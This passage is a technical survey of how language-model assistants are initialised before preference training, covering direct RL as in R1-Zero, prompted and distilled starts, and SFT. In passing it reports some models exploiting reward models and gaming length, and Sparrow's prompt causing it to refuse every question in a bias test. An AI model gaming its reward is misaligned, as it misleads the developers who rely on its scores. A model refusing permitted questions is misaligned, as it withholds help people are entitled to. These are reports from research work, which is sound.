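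### Direct training with checkable answers

The case for skipping SFT became much stronger in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the company trained it without any demonstrations, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025.

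R1-Zero's template presented each problem as a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant had to give its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own pair of tags. Training used two equally weighted rewards, one for correctness and one for format. Guo and colleagues avoided using a reward model because they had found that models learn to exploit reward models in long runs.

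At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO updated it on the results. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The KL penalty was light, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the current one. The pretrained model was the reference for less than 4% of the run, so it could hardly limit how far training moved the model away from it.

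During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, without having been fine-tuned on demonstrations of this.

The starting model was well suited to this. If its success rate were 15.6% on every problem, 93% of 16-answer groups would contain at least one correct answer, so most groups would give GRPO a training signal. Guo and colleagues say that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base had therefore already been trained on many texts that resembled demonstrations, even though it had not gone through SFT.

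Smaller models can improve in the same way. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems each. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. All ten models improved. The averages below are over six mathematics benchmarks, for five of the models.

| Pretrained model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
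| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 5.3% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3% | 29.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9% | 61.9% |

Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to give a final answer and stop, which a pretrained model often fails to do. But training seems to have done more than that, at least for Mistral Small 24B. On two competition benchmarks, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the pretrained one even when each had up to 128 attempts per problem. If training had only made the model more likely to give solutions it could already find easily, the gap should have shrunk with more attempts.

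Zeng and colleagues also tried starting this model from SFT on short worked solutions. The SFT model began with higher accuracy than the pretrained model but finished with lower accuracy, and the final gap was larger after 500 steps of SFT than after 100. This result gives some support to DeepSeek's suspicion about human demonstrations on these checkable tasks, though the demonstrations here were short and did not include the checking and backtracking that the model developed in the direct run.

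### Why DeepSeek added demonstrations anyway

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its output was unpleasant to read. It mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the two languages that dominated its pretraining data. It was also weak at writing and general questions. The reward did nothing to correct these problems, because a correct answer scored the same whichever languages the reasoning used.

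For R1, the researchers therefore began with a "cold start", a small SFT stage on thousands of examples written in a more conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, these included output from the direct run, R1-Zero, after filtering and correction by human annotators. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered accuracy, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the text easier to read.

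Guo and colleagues report scores for the intermediate models, which show what the direct start gained and lost.

| Benchmark | Scored by | R1-Zero | After cold-start SFT | After RL on reasoning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | known answers | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | known answers | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | known answers | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
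| LiveCodeBench | program tests | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | automatic checks | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | a model judge | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | a model judge | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

After 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, R1-Zero scored higher than the final R1 on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. On the two chat benchmarks, where another model judges the answers in place of people, it scored far below a model that had only had SFT on a few thousand examples.

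The table does not isolate the effect of the starting model, because R1-Zero and R1 also differed in how they were trained. R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens late in its training, while the limit in R1's first reinforcement learning stage was 32,768. Only R1 had the language reward. Either difference could explain why R1-Zero was still ahead on mathematics.

DeepSeek did not try preference optimisation from R1-Zero or from the pretrained model either. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because the model began to exploit the reward models when trained on them for longer. That stage started from an SFT model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* notes that DeepSeek had gone back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the larger dataset that the earlier stages had helped to produce.

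A larger direct run had similar problems and ended up with a similar remedy. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter pretrained model on checkable problems without human-written demonstrations. They report that simply scaling up the usual recipe produced reasoning that was hard to read and much too long. They also had to change how the algorithm treats rare tokens, since the pretrained model seldom reasoned step by step. PPO usually removes a token's gradient once its probability rises to 1.2 times its old value, so an update can take a token from 50% to 60%, but a token at 0.1% only to 0.12%. Tang and colleagues kept the gradient for such tokens and capped its weight instead.

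After the first stage, they sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the shortest correct one and had the model remove redundant parts. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on these shortened solutions and continued reinforcement learning from there without a KL penalty. This is effectively SFT with demonstrations from a model rather than people. Both projects used direct training to produce demonstrations for a better starting model.

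### Templates and format rules

The template matters more for a pretrained model than for a chat model, because only the template makes the text look like a task. The best template also depends on the model's pretraining data. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several templates on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Before any further training, Qwen2.5 models were most accurate with no template. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more reliably with a suitable one.

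A poor template can therefore make direct training look better than it is. If the template lowers the pretrained model's accuracy, the first steps of reinforcement learning recover ability the model already had, and the whole rise appears in the results as a gain. A fair baseline is the pretrained model's best score under any reasonable template.

Zeng and colleagues found that complicated prompts often made training unstable when a model was bad at following instructions. They used simpler prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the smallest Qwen models.

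They also tested a strict format rule that gave a reward of −1 to any answer without its result in a box. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed under this rule, and its answers became longer early in training while its accuracy did not improve. A correct answer without a box earns less than a wrong answer in one, so a model that rarely uses boxes learns to use them before it learns any mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B could follow the rule from the start, but it also lost accuracy later in training.

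R1-Zero was also trained with a format reward and did well, so such rewards are not always harmful. The difference may come from the size of the model or the form of the reward, since DeepSeek added a format score to the accuracy score. For a small pretrained model, it seems safer to write a checker that can find the answer in untidy text. A checker can do this when the answer is a number, but a labeller comparing two untidy answers cannot ignore the mess so easily.

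### DPO without an SFT model

DPO can train a pretrained model on other models' answers, but if both answers in each pair are assistant-like, the model learns which is better without learning to be an assistant. The DPO formula depends only on the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer, so qualities they share, such as addressing the question, staying in the assistant's role and stopping at the right place, largely cancel out. For example, training raises the probability of stopping after the preferred answer and lowers it after the rejected one.

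An ablation by Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) in *Zephyr* fits this account. They applied DPO to Mistral 7B with and without SFT first, using comparisons judged by GPT-4 instead of humans. The model without SFT did far worse on chat benchmarks, and they concluded that it had failed to learn from the feedback.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) recommend using the SFT model that generated the answers being compared as the reference model. If that model is unavailable, they advise first training the pretrained model on the preferred answers, which needs no new data but is still SFT. They recommend this because DPO assumes that the reference model resembles the source of the answers, and a raw pretrained model usually does not.

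### Signs that the start is too raw

The most visible symptom is a response that runs on until it hits the length limit. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of such responses stayed below 5% for most of their models but was high for Mistral 7B, whose responses were gibberish in several languages. Average length alone would have suggested that Mistral was learning to reason for longer, and its benchmark scores more than tripled during the same training. A test that checks only the final answer can reward such a model even though a person would reject nearly everything it wrote.

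If the starting model tends to ramble, a learned reward model that favours long answers will make the rambling worse. Zheng and colleagues found this bias when they looked at the cases where their Chinese reward model disagreed most with people. It had favoured much longer answers, often with invented facts.

When a model continues past its reply and writes the user's next message, developers usually cut the text at that point. If they cut it before scoring, the reward is the same whether or not the model would have continued, so training does little to teach it to stop by itself. If they score the full text, the reward model has to score an invented conversation, which is unlike anything the labellers compared. A penalty for failing to stop helps only if the model already stops some of the time.

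Training can also collapse when the problems are too hard. Mistral 7B got steadily worse as Zeng and colleagues trained it on harder problems, and on the hardest set its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5 7B did best when trained on that same set. If easier problems are available, switching to them may therefore make a direct run work without SFT. Training on human preferences has no equally simple adjustment, though developers could start with requests the pretrained model already handles fairly well.

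A rising reward also doesn't prove that training is working. In some of Zheng and colleagues' PPO runs, the reward rose while human and GPT-4 evaluations showed no improvement in the answers. The answers became uniformly long, and the model assigned unusually high probability to its own repetitive text. These runs started from an SFT model, so collapse alone doesn't show that the starting model had too little adaptation. Bad samples before preference training begins are clearer evidence of that.

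Those samples also determine how useful the human labels are. If half of the pretrained model's outputs are real answers, only a quarter of randomly drawn pairs contain two real answers. Half contain one, and the remaining quarter contain none. If 90% of outputs are real answers, about four in five pairs contain two. Developers can discard the failures and sample again, as Ziegler and colleagues did, but at a rate of 50% this doubles the number of samples needed. It also leaves the reward model without examples of the failures that the language model will keep producing during training.

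## Starting from a prompted model, or from one trained to imitate it

A prompt can turn many of a pretrained model's non-answers into answers before any fine-tuning. Developers can then run preference optimisation with the prompt in place, or first train the model to behave as if the prompt were there. Anthropic did the latter for its early assistants, while DeepMind kept prompts in place when training Sparrow, a 2022 dialogue agent. Both projects optimised for human preferences, whereas the 2026 results on distilled prompts discussed later in this section come from tasks with checkable answers.

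### What a prompt changes

Let p(y | x) be the probability that a pretrained model assigns to answer y after request x. If the developers put text C before the request, the same weights give p(y | C, x) instead. If adding C raises the share of good answers from 1% to 20%, it helps sampling as much as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did in the earlier worked example.

PPO and GRPO work the same way with a prompt, except that C comes before x in the model's input. The reference model should get the prompt too. Otherwise, an answer with a probability of 20% with the prompt and 1% without it has a log ratio of log 20, or about 3.0, so the penalty takes 3β off its reward before training has changed anything. This would push the model to ignore the prompt. When both models get C, the penalty starts at zero, and the best reachable model is a reweighted version of the prompted model.

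This kind of training specifies what the model should do after the prompt C but not without it, so developers normally have to keep C when they release the model, unless they vary the prompt during training.

### A prompt of fourteen conversations

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-documented example. Two of the researchers wrote the HHH ("helpful, honest and harmless") prompt, which consists of fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They wrote it ad hoc, before they had evaluations to tune it on. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour.

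The researchers tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On about 200 hand-written pairs of better and worse answers, the prompt improved the models' choices, and larger models gained more. The prompt also lowered scores from an automatic toxicity detector. The toxicity test was not quite fair, because the prompted models received a request for a non-toxic continuation, while the plain models received only the start of a sentence.

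People compared the models in about 6,000 head-to-head judgements. Askell and colleagues left out unprompted models because they would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped in the right place, so the human results only compare one prompt with another. A prompt with a single conversation won 44% of comparisons against the full prompt of fourteen conversations at 13 billion parameters, and 47% at 52 billion. Most of the benefit may come from establishing the format, with the other thirteen conversations adding a little.

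The prompt hurt small models on tasks with checkable answers. When code-trained models wrote Python functions that had to pass tests, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. The researchers suspect that the prompt confuses small models.

In Askell and colleagues' models, the prompt also took up roughly four-fifths of the 8,192-token context window, leaving about 1,500 tokens for other text.

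### Context distillation step by step

Context distillation trains a model without the prompt to give the same token probabilities as the model with it. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself has a different effect, which Askell and colleagues illustrate with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with these numbers in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on them learns to count, but does not predict 64 as the first number when its context is empty. Similarly, fine-tuning on the prompt's fourteen conversations makes a model more likely to produce those conversations, whereas the developers want it to behave as if the conversations were in its context.

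The distillation loss is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C), p_θ(X) ),

where p₀ is the original model with the prompt C, p_θ is the model in training without it, and X is ordinary text. The procedure has four steps.

1. The developers collect text. Half comes from the pretraining data. The other half consists of questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, with a highly rated answer in the assistant's place.
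2. They put the HHH prompt and a marker that opens a new user turn before each text. The pretrained 52-billion-parameter model reads the whole sequence and predicts each token.
3. For each token after the prompt, they store the 50 highest log-probabilities and the tokens they belong to.
4. They remove the prompt and train a model on the same texts. At each position, the loss compares its probabilities with the stored ones over 51 categories, one for each stored token and one for the rest of the vocabulary combined.

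Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give their settings for training a model to imitate a prompted one. They used a learning rate 0.05 times that of pretraining, decaying to zero, and batches of 32 sequences. Training covered 350 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 400 billion used in pretraining.

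An invented example with three stored tokens instead of 50 shows what the loss does. The models are predicting the first word of an answer to the question about sleep.

| First word | Prompted model | Unprompted, before training | Unprompted, later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Try" | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| "Going" | 30% | 10% | 28% |
| "There" | 15% | 20% | 17% |
| anything else | 5% | 60% | 10% |

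Before training, the loss is

0.50 × log(0.50/0.10) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.10) + 0.15 × log(0.15/0.20) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.60),

which comes to 0.80 + 0.33 − 0.04 − 0.12, or 0.97 nats. The gradient on each category's score is the unprompted model's probability minus the prompted model's. Training therefore raises "Try" most strongly, raises "Going" about half as strongly, and lowers "anything else". With the later probabilities, the loss is 0.02 nats.

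If the Stack Exchange answer begins with "Going", SFT would make "Try" less likely, while distillation would keep both words likely, in the prompted model's proportions. Distillation should therefore cause less of the collapse that GIFT's developers attribute to standard SFT, although neither Anthropic paper tests this. The last category covers all the remaining words. The loss constrains their total probability but not how the model divides it among them, so a rare word can become more or less likely without changing the loss.

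### How close the copy came

The distilled models performed about as well as the prompted ones on the toxicity tests and on many, but not all, of the other evaluations. When people compared the two, the distilled model won 46% of the time at both 13 and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues describe the prompted model as preferred about 53% of the time, and call this weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse.

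Some loss is unsurprising, because the training texts came from the web rather than from the model's own answers. In a real conversation, the distilled model continues text it wrote itself, and a small early deviation can lead to passages unlike anything in the distillation data. Also, only half the texts were laid out as exchanges with an assistant.

Distillation has an advantage for small models, which may follow the prompt poorly. The researchers trained models of every size on probabilities stored from the largest model, so a small model could learn from one that followed the prompt well.

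### From the distilled model to a trained assistant

Bai and colleagues started all their RLHF models from distilled models. The 52-billion-parameter distilled model also wrote the answers for their first dataset. Crowdworkers talked to it, saw two replies at each turn and picked one. This produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for red-teaming. In red-teaming, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse of the two.

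The distilled model also wrote the replies for the next round of comparisons. It produced several at a time, usually 16, and a reward model trained on the first dataset selected which ones to show. This round added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 for red-teaming. In total, the distilled model supplied the candidates for about 140,000 of the 162,000 comparisons. Only the last 22,000 included replies from models trained with reinforcement learning.

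In Bai and colleagues' project, the starting model had its influence mainly through its initial weights and its part in the data, and much less as a reference model. They set β to 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty seldom exceeded 0.1 points. A gap of that size corresponds to a 52.5% preference in the Bradley-Terry formula. They say the penalty might have been unnecessary.

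The final assistant was good by the standards of the time. Crowdworkers preferred its replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues treat this result with caution. It shows that a large model can go from pretraining to a useful assistant without SFT on demonstrations. But they didn't compare it with a model that started from SFT, which might have worked as well or better.

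Smaller models were generally harder to stabilise during training, even though every size started from the same recipe. The researchers suggest that this was because almost all the comparisons came from the 52-billion-parameter model, so the reward models had seen few answers like those of the smaller models.

### Sparrow's three starting points

DeepMind's project is harder to classify, and *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes it inconsistently. DeepMind began collecting data with Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters, given a hand-written dialogue prompt. OpenAI had used a prompted GPT-3 as a baseline for InstructGPT, but here the prompted model wrote the first answers that people judged. According to the paper's overview of the method, reinforcement learning also started from this prompted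 model. According to its detailed account, the researchers could start from either Chinchilla or an SFT model, and they used the SFT model for the final Sparrow. In one set of ablations, all the reinforcement learning models started from Chinchilla.

The SFT data came from the project's own dialogues, in which models, including the prompted one, wrote the replies instead of people. The researchers kept the replies that raters preferred, along with dialogues that raters had judged at least good and free of rule violations.

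The researchers kept using prompts during reinforcement learning, whichever weights the run began from. For answers that didn't use a web search, they chose at random between Sparrow's prompt, an older prompt and no prompt. They also applied a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.2, for diverging from the starting model.

Glaese and colleagues call the SFT model "a better initial starting point for RL" but give no figures for this, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. Neither the results nor the appendices on training and evaluation compare runs that differ only in whether they began from Chinchilla or from the SFT model. The ablations show that training from Chinchilla can work, since raters preferred the trained models to the prompted one, but they include no matching run from SFT. The claim may well be right, and the researchers presumably had some experience behind it.

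Comparisons of the prompted and SFT models before reinforcement learning are mixed. The SFT model broke fewer rules when people tried to make it misbehave. But when the models answered factual questions and showed a web page with the answer, raters judged 70% of the prompted model's answers to be both plausible and supported by the page, against 57% of the SFT model's.

That gap is about three standard errors, but it doesn't account for how often each model showed a page. The last column is the product of the first two, which estimates how often a factual question received a supported answer.

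| Model | Supported and plausible, if a page was shown | Page shown when needed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, one answer | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| SFT, one answer | 57% | 84% | 48% |
| Prompted, best of 8 | 71% | 88% | 62% |
| SFT, best of 8 | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| Final Sparrow, best of 8 | 78% | 84% | 66% |

With one answer each, the two models performed about equally well. The prompted model was more selective about when to search, which seems to explain its higher score. When reward models picked the best of eight answers, the SFT model did better on every measure. This is indirect support for the researchers' claim, since reinforcement learning also depends on whether good answers appear among several samples.

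Ziegler and colleagues compared a pretrained start with an SFT start on human preferences in 2019, and Sparrow's developers compared the prompted and SFT models as finished systems. One 2024 survey of RLHF is therefore too sweeping when it says that no comparison of the possible starting models was made. However, neither project published preference-optimisation runs that differed only in whether they started from a prompted model or an SFT model.

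### Prompts that write the training data

Developers can also use prompts to produce training data and then discard the prompts. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a model trained with RLHF to be helpful but not to be harmless, and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. They then prompted the model to criticise its own answer according to a written principle, and prompted it again to rewrite the answer. They repeated this cycle with different principles, producing four revisions for each of about 183,000 requests.

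They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it wouldn't become evasive. Reinforcement learning started from the resulting SFT model and used another model's judgements instead of human ones for harmlessness. The researchers say they used the supervised stage to shift the model's answers early, so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration and time.

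The method needs no human-written demonstrations of harmless answers, but people still wrote the principles and made the comparisons used to train the helpful model that wrote the drafts. Unlike context distillation, it trains on sampled answers rather than the model's probabilities, so like other SFT it can discard good alternatives. Using several revisions for each request should reduce this effect.

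Prompts can also produce comparisons. In 2023, Yang, Klein and colleagues proposed *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation). For each request, they sampled one answer with a prompt that encouraged the wanted quality, such as harmlessness, and one with a prompt that encouraged its opposite. They labelled the first answer as better without asking anyone to judge the pair, trained a reward model on the labels and optimised a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model against it.

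The more common approach samples two answers with the same prompt and asks a model to choose. The answers are often so similar that the choice is mostly noise, particularly if a small model makes it. Contrasting prompts make the answers differ more. In Yang and colleagues' tests, human and GPT-4 judges preferred the results of contrasting prompts to those of the same-prompt approach and of context distillation. However, some labels will be wrong, since a model may ignore its prompt. The reward model can also learn to recognise traces of the two prompts instead of the quality they were meant to produce.

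### How far prompting goes by itself

If a prompt could make a pretrained model as good as a fine-tuned one, there would be little reason to do SFT first. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues made a case close to this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They generated answers with Llama 2 7B Chat and checked what the pretrained Llama 2 7B would have predicted at each position. The chat model's token was the pretrained model's most likely prediction 78% of the time and among its top three 92% of the time. Most of the exceptions were stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and safety warnings.

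URIAL is a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with a short description of the assistant and three example answers in a careful, well-organised style. With GPT-4 as the judge, Mistral 7B with URIAL did better than Mistral's own fine-tuned version, and Llama 2 70B with URIAL roughly matched its chat version.

The token percentages make the two models look closer than they are. The test gives the pretrained model the chat model's text up to each point, so the pretrained model never continues from its own tokens. In a 100-token answer, about eight tokens would fall outside the pretrained model's top three predictions. If it gave each of them a probability of 5%, those eight alone would make the whole answer 26 billion times less likely. A few stylistic tokens can determine whether a model gives an answer at all, and reinforcement learning from the pretrained model would have to find them by sampling.

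Hao Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the stronger claim in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). On two chat benchmarks scored by models, URIAL usually did worse than the developers' own fine-tuned models. Better-chosen examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and adding more examples brought limited gains. When the researchers used the same small set of examples for prompting and for fine-tuning, the two methods gave similar results on single questions, but fine-tuning did better on follow-up questions.

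Prompting therefore looks competitive with fine-tuning when a team has only a handful of good examples, but less so when it has a large SFT dataset. Both studies measure model quality before preference optimisation, using another model instead of human judges, so neither shows which starting model would be better afterwards.

### Distilling on the model's own answers

Recent work on context distillation addresses the mismatch between web text and the model's own writing. In on-policy context distillation, the student model answers each request without the prompt, and the teacher reads the same answer with the prompt in front. Training then reduces

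KL( student(y | x), teacher(y | C, x) )

at each token. The student learns from the passages that it actually writes, including its mistakes.

This loss also swaps the two distributions in Anthropic's loss. The average is now over the student's answers, so the loss mainly penalises answers that are unlikely under the prompted teacher. In the first-word example, the loss before training would be 1.28 nats, nearly all of it from the 60% on "anything else". Missing one of the teacher's good answers adds little to the loss. If the teacher splits its probability equally between two answers and the student always gives the first, this loss is only 0.69 nats, whereas Anthropic's would be infinite. A student trained this way may therefore start preference optimisation with fewer poor answers but also less variety.

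Restoring the prompt can make such students less accurate. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts in 14 combinations of model and task, all with checkable results, and tested each student with and without the prompt. In eight of the 14, the student was less accurate with the prompt, which turned many of its correct answers into wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly or games won for five of the combinations.

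| Student and task | Before, no prompt | Before, with prompt | After, no prompt | After, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban puzzles | 5.5 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 75.8 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B with a 4B teacher, FrozenLake game | 0.0 | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 |

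The problem is clearest in the first row. After distillation, the Llama model did slightly better without the prompt than it had done with it before. Putting the prompt back then lowered its score by 9.5 points, and the model gave wrong answers to 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly. The last two rows show that this does not always happen.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which only constrains the student's behaviour without the prompt. Its behaviour with the prompt can drift because training changes the weights used for both. Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second KL term that trains the student's predictions with the prompt to match its predictions without the prompt, which are treated as fixed. In 12 of the 14 combinations, this reduced the share of correct answers that the prompt spoiled, and the average reduction over all 14 was 7.2 points.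 The remedy can lower performance if the prompt is still useful. In the FrozenLake row, the student's win rate with the prompt fell from 86.5% to 70.1%.

These experiments used one training run per combination, and all the students were chat or instruction-tuned models rather than pretrained ones. The tasks were also much narrower than general conversation. Askell and colleagues had a more encouraging result on their hand-written pairs, where two example conversations improved a model fine-tuned directly on the HHH prompt. A team that distils a prompt should still test the model in the exact format used in the next stage. If preference optimisation or the released product adds a system prompt similar to the distilled one, the starting model may perform worse than it did in tests without a prompt.

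### Weighing a prompted start

The main advantage of starting from a prompted model is that it needs almost no data. A few people can write fourteen conversations, or URIAL's three, in far less time than it takes to collect thousands of demonstrations, and they can change the assistant's behaviour by editing a text file. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so the pretrained model doesn't permanently lose any abilities. Distillation does change the weights, but Anthropic's version limited the change by using a low learning rate and a target that keeps some probability on alternative answers.

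Running a model with the prompt uses extra memory and computation. Bai and colleagues limited most answers in reinforcement learning to 128 tokens, but with the HHH prompt the model would have had to process about 6,700 tokens before each one. Software can process a shared prompt once and reuse the result for many answers, but only until the next update changes the weights. Sparrow's context window held only 2,048 tokens, so Glaese and colleagues cut each search result to 500 characters to leave room for the prompt and the conversation. Current models have far longer windows, so computation is now the bigger concern. Distillation removes the extra memory use and computation.

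Small changes to a prompt's wording can have large effects. Sparrow's prompt included examples of the agent declining to answer, and the model then declined every question in a test of social bias. The researchers had to add worked examples before they could measure bias. They also wrote a version of the prompt without some of the cautious replies to make rule-breaking easier. A prompt that causes refusals would fill the comparisons with pairs of refusals, from which developers would learn little.

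The choice also depends on model size. The evidence for prompting comes mainly from models with at least 7 billion parameters, and Anthropic's results on code suggest that a long prompt can reduce performance in models below about 13 billion. Newer small models follow prompts better than those of 2021, so the threshold has probably fallen. If a small model can't use the prompt, it can be distilled from a larger one, as long as the later comparisons include answers like the small model's own.

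The prompted model also sets an approximate ceiling on distillation, because the loss is lowest when the student copies it exactly. The student can still be more accurate, however. Wang and colleagues' Sokoban student won 51.8% of games without the prompt, compared with 43.0% for the original model with it, perhaps because on-policy training concentrates on the teacher's more likely moves. But a prompt mostly selects among things the model can already do. Askell and colleagues worry that it produces an imitation of an honest expert instead of a model that is honest about its own abilities. Such an imitation might imply that it can book a flight, for example. Correcting this takes feedback on the model's actual answers.

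Prompting a large pretrained model is a good way for a team building an assistant to collect its first comparisons. If no demonstrations are available, the distilled model is also a reasonable starting point for preference optimisation. Once people have judged enough answers, the team can fine-tune on the ones they preferred, as DeepMind did. This gives the team an SFT starting model without anyone writing demonstrations, though its quality depends on how good the prompted model's best answers were.

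## Starting from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations

Most developers of assistants fine-tune the pretrained model on demonstrations before they optimise it for preferences. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can use thousands of examples, far more than a prompt usually holds. But the model also learns the demonstrators' weaknesses, and preference optimisation corrects only some of them. The experiments that made SFT models the standard starting point relied on human preferences.

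### Collecting the demonstrations

Developers first need prompts like those users will send. When OpenAI began building InstructGPT, customers seldom gave plain instructions to GPT-3, its pretrained model, so labellers wrote the first prompts, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI trained an early model on demonstrations for these prompts and collected the requests customers made to it through a test interface. The researchers removed near-duplicates and prompts with personal information, and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. They also split the data by user, so no test prompt came from a customer whose requests were in the training set.

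The answers can come from people, from existing text or from another model. For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues mostly used existing text. They took 400 high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange with the top answer to each, and excluded answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They added 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit, 50 examples from a collection of language tasks and 200 answers they wrote themselves.

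Paid demonstrations aren't always good. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, says that data from different vendors led to markedly different models. Meta had people write both the prompts and the answers, and its results improved when it replaced millions of third-party examples with a much smaller set of its own.

### What the loss measures

For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the SFT loss is

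L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Each term in the loss depends on the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrator's next token, given the prompt and the demonstrator's earlier tokens. The sum normally covers only the answer, which matters most when prompts are long. In InstructGPT's data, the contractors' prompts averaged 437 tokens and their answers only 38, so 92% of the terms in a loss over both would have come from the prompts.

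The loss treats all departures from the demonstration alike, whether or not they matter to a reader. Suppose the prompt is "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" and the demonstration is "It fell in 1989". Two hypothetical models give the demonstration's tokens these probabilities.

| Token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "It" | 90% | 90% |
| "fell" | 50% | 95% |
| "in" | 95% | 95% |
| "1989" | 95% | 50% |
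| end of answer | 90% | 90% |
| Total loss | 1.0 nats | 1.0 nats |

Suppose model A puts the rest of its probability for the second word on the synonym "collapsed", and model B puts the rest of its probability for the year on "1979", which is wrong. Model A's answers are nearly always right, while about half of model B's are wrong. Yet their losses are equal, and training penalizes the synonym as much as the wrong date. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give this as one reason why imitation falls short of what people want. They add that the loss also rewards a model for copying bad demonstrations.

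SFT can also be written as reinforcement learning with an odd reward. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a version in which every answer except the exact demonstrated one gets zero reward, however good it is. The reward for the demonstrated answer is 1 divided by the model's probability of writing it, so the reward is 2 if the model would write that answer half the time and 1,000 if it would write it once in 1,000 attempts.

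The loss is therefore a poor guide to which SFT model to use. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, did not correlate with answer quality, so they chose checkpoints by hand using 50 held-out prompts. Ouyang and colleagues chose their SFT model by its reward-model score, which predicted human preferences better than the loss on held-out demonstrations did.

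### The recipe takes shape with summaries

Stiennon and colleagues used the same Reddit summaries as Ziegler and colleagues, but with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. They filtered about three million posts down to 123,169, each with a summary by its author, and trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate these summaries. They then used the SFT model for all four of the starting model's usual purposes.

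After preference optimisation on about 65,000 comparisons, the 1.3-billion-parameter model produced summaries that labellers preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. Labellers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time, even after the researchers corrected for the summaries' greater length.

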